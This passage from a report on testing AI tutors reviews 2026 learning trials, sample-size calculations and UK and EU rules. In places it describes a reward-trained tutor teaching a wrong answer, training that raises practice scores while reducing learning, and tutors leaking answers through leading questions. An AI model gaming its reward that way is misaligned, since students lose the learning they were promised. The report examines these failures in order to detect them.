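The trial also gives a reason to distrust low scores from simulated students. LearnLM 2.0 barely helped the simulated student in the Zurich tests, but a LearnLM model of about the same generation did at least as well as human tutors in the trial. The results don't contradict each other, because the problems were different and the supervisors helped. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation might have dropped a useful tutor.

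### Trials published in 2026

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and another essay.

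Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21). With 211 people, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations. Adjusting for what students knew beforehand can narrow that margin, but the size of the lasting benefit remains uncertain.

Like the Turkish students with GPT Base, these students used an ordinary chatbot, but it seems to have helped them. The way they used it may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and classed 61% of AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. The essays by that 9% earned higher marks than the control group's in the first session, but the advantage disappeared a week later, when they had to write alone. This is weak evidence,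 since the percentages imply that the 9% were only about seven students, and they chose their own way of using the AI. Still, nobody can tell from the chatbot alone how students will use it, so a tutor needs to be tested with the kind of student it is for.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with students preparing for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Students who used Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the post-test than students who revised as usual (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48). But only 644 of the 929 students who took the pre-test also took the post-test, and the control group lost a larger share of its students (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%).

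Uneven dropout can create a difference even if the tutor has no effect. In a pessimistic case, the extra students who stayed in the Medly group were all among its best scorers. Removing them would reduce the estimate to roughly 0.18, assuming scores follow a bell curve. This kind of dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could explain nearly half.

*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Students took a pre-test, spent an hour in their assigned condition and then took a post-test with different questions. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent learning gains, meaning that the gains differed by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. But the margin is wide enough to include a harm as large as the one from GPT Base in the Turkish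 experiment, and the post-test came straight after the tutoring.

### A staged test for a tutor trained by reinforcement learning

None of these trials compared a tutor trained by reinforcement learning with the same model before that training. A developer could make this comparison in three stages, starting each new stage only if the results so far are good enough.

In an expert review, experienced teachers read the tutor's conversations with simulated students, mixed with conversations from the untrained model, without knowing which model produced each one. The sample should include the highest-reward conversations and some in which the student presses for the answer. A mathematics teacher would very likely have noticed that the tutor in the calculator conversation was teaching the wrong answer.

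Even if teachers find no serious fault in 300 randomly chosen conversations, about 1% of all conversations could still contain one. The developer should also decide before testing which findings will stop the release, since OpenAI released its GPT‑4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

In a *supervised pilot*, a few classes use the tutor while teachers approve each message, as in the LearnLM trial. The developer records how often and why teachers step in, how often students ask for the answer, and when students give up. A pilot is too small to measure learning, but it can reveal problems that no simulated student would cause. If the tutor will eventually work unsupervised, the teachers should then move from approving messages to reading them soon after they are sent. Otherwise the next stage will measure the teachers' skill as well as the tutor's.

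The developer runs a randomised trial in which students get the trained tutor, the same model before reward training, or their usual lessons. Comparing the two tutors shows what the reward training did, and comparing the trained tutor with usual lessons shows whether a school would benefit from using it. Students take an unaided test straight after the lessons and another, which includes new kinds of problem, about a month later. The analysis should count all students in their assigned group, even if they stopped using the tutor, because those who persist are probably more motivated.

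If students taught by the trained tutor did better during practice than students taught by the untrained model, but worse on the delayed test, that would be direct evidence that training had raised the score while reducing learning.

The developer should also report results by prior attainment. A tutor that withholds answers may suit strong students but leave weak ones stuck, and the average result would not show this. It is best to define the groups before the trial, because a researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the students will find a difference by chance.

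### How many students does a trial need?

The number depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. Take an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 54th percentile. For two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *d* = 0.1, *n* is 1,568. Practical details then change the total for both groups:

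| Step | Students needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 3,140 |
| Adjust for a pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test | 1,600 |
| Allow for 30% of students dropping out | 2,290 |
| Assign whole classes of 25 instead of individuals | 5,030 |

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, while the dropout rate is close to that in the Medly trials. Assigning whole classes stops students from sharing one tutor's help with the other group. But classmates tend to have similar scores, so each extra student in a class adds less information. The last row assumes that 5% of the variation in scores lies between classes, which multiplies the number of students needed by 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2.

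Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students. Detecting a 0.1 difference in the effect between the weaker and stronger halves of the students also takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of 0.1.

The comparison between the trained and untrained tutor may need the largest trial. In the retest by Macina and colleagues, simulated students learned about equally from both, and the difference with real students could be just as small. Large harms are easier to detect, and with individual assignment and the same assumptions, about 630 students are enough to detect an effect as large as GPT Base's −0.19.

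### Cost, delay and the risk to pupils

A trial with thousands of students would cost far more than training a small tutor. If every developer had to run one before release, small research groups could release almost nothing. The size of the trial could instead depend on the intended use. A few hundred students may be enough for a tutor that one school plans to try, while a company that sells to thousands of schools can afford a trial large enough to detect smaller effects.

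Models also change faster than trials can be completed. The LearnLM trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, and by the time the results came out, the paper recommended using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for any replication. A result for one version may not hold for the next, even with the same reward, since tutors trained in Zurich with similar penalties behaved quite differently from each other.

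Repeating short trials for each version is a partial solution. Schools ran the Medly trials as part of ordinary revision, and *StudentBench* randomly assigns students among several AI tutors, so researchers can add a new model without designing a new study. But short trials favour immediate tests. A developer could retest some of the same students a month later, while the next version is still in training, and keep the tested version in use until the new one has passed.

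The risk to students is a more serious objection. Students in the GPT Base group probably did worse on their exam than they would have without the chatbot, and a trial of another bad tutor can harm students in the same way. But many students already use chatbots that nobody has tested for learning. Releasing an untested tutor exposes far more students to the same risk, and without a control group, nobody may notice the harm. This justifies running trials, but the students in them still need protection. They and their parents should be able to refuse, teachers should be able to stop the trial early, and a group that falls behind should get extra lessons.

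Monitoring after release can catch faults that are too rare to appear in a trial, such as a tutor that gives answers away only to a few very insistent students. Monitoring alone can't show whether students would have learned more without the tutor. A school system could find out by introducing a new version in randomly chosen schools first and comparing their later exam results with those of schools still waiting. Counting how often the tutor gives answers away is easier, but it is another proxy for learning.

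### What do official rules require?

In England, the Department for Education publishes *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for developers and schools. The department expects developers to test products with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users" before release, and to repeat the tests for new versions and models. For products aimed at children, the testers should include children. Suppliers should have robust and transparent evidence for their claims.

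The standards don't specify how much testing is enough. They don't call for a control group, a delayed test or any particular number of students, and the testing they describe mostly covers safety and consistent performance.

In January 2026 the Department for Education added standards on cognitive development, which address learning more directly. Under these standards, developers should publish a plan stating how they expect the product to affect children's development, which outcomes they will measure and how often they will review them. Experts should keep monitoring the effect on learners. By default, a product should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often learners ask it to do their thinking for them.

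A tutor could follow the rule about hints and still give away answers through questions such as "2+3=?". The outcome measures in the published plan are therefore more informative than checking whether the tutor follows the rule, provided that developers test students without help.

The government also plans to test AI tools itself. The minister Baroness Smith of Malvern said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), that the EdTech Testbeds programme would try them out in real schools and colleges and evaluate, among other things, their effect on learner outcomes.

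Many AI tutors will fall outside the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, although its wording might seem to cover any tutor that adapts to its student. The Act's strictest testing requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are used only to steer a student's learning, according to the text of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

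The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* suggest a narrower reading of "high-risk". A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but a language app that students choose to use for feedback is not. Neither is a learning companion that adapts to a student with dyslexia but plays no part in grading. The Commission published its guidelines on this classification as a draft in May 2026, according to IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

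Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market, to check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the AI Act's requirements. Testing in real-world conditions is allowed but not required, so a provider could comply without measuring whether students learn.

These obligations will not apply to high-risk uses, such as those in education, until 2 December 2027, under an amending law signed on 8 July 2026 (EUR-Lex). The start was postponed partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management has been published, and the rest are still in development.

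High-risk systems put on the market before December 2027 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.
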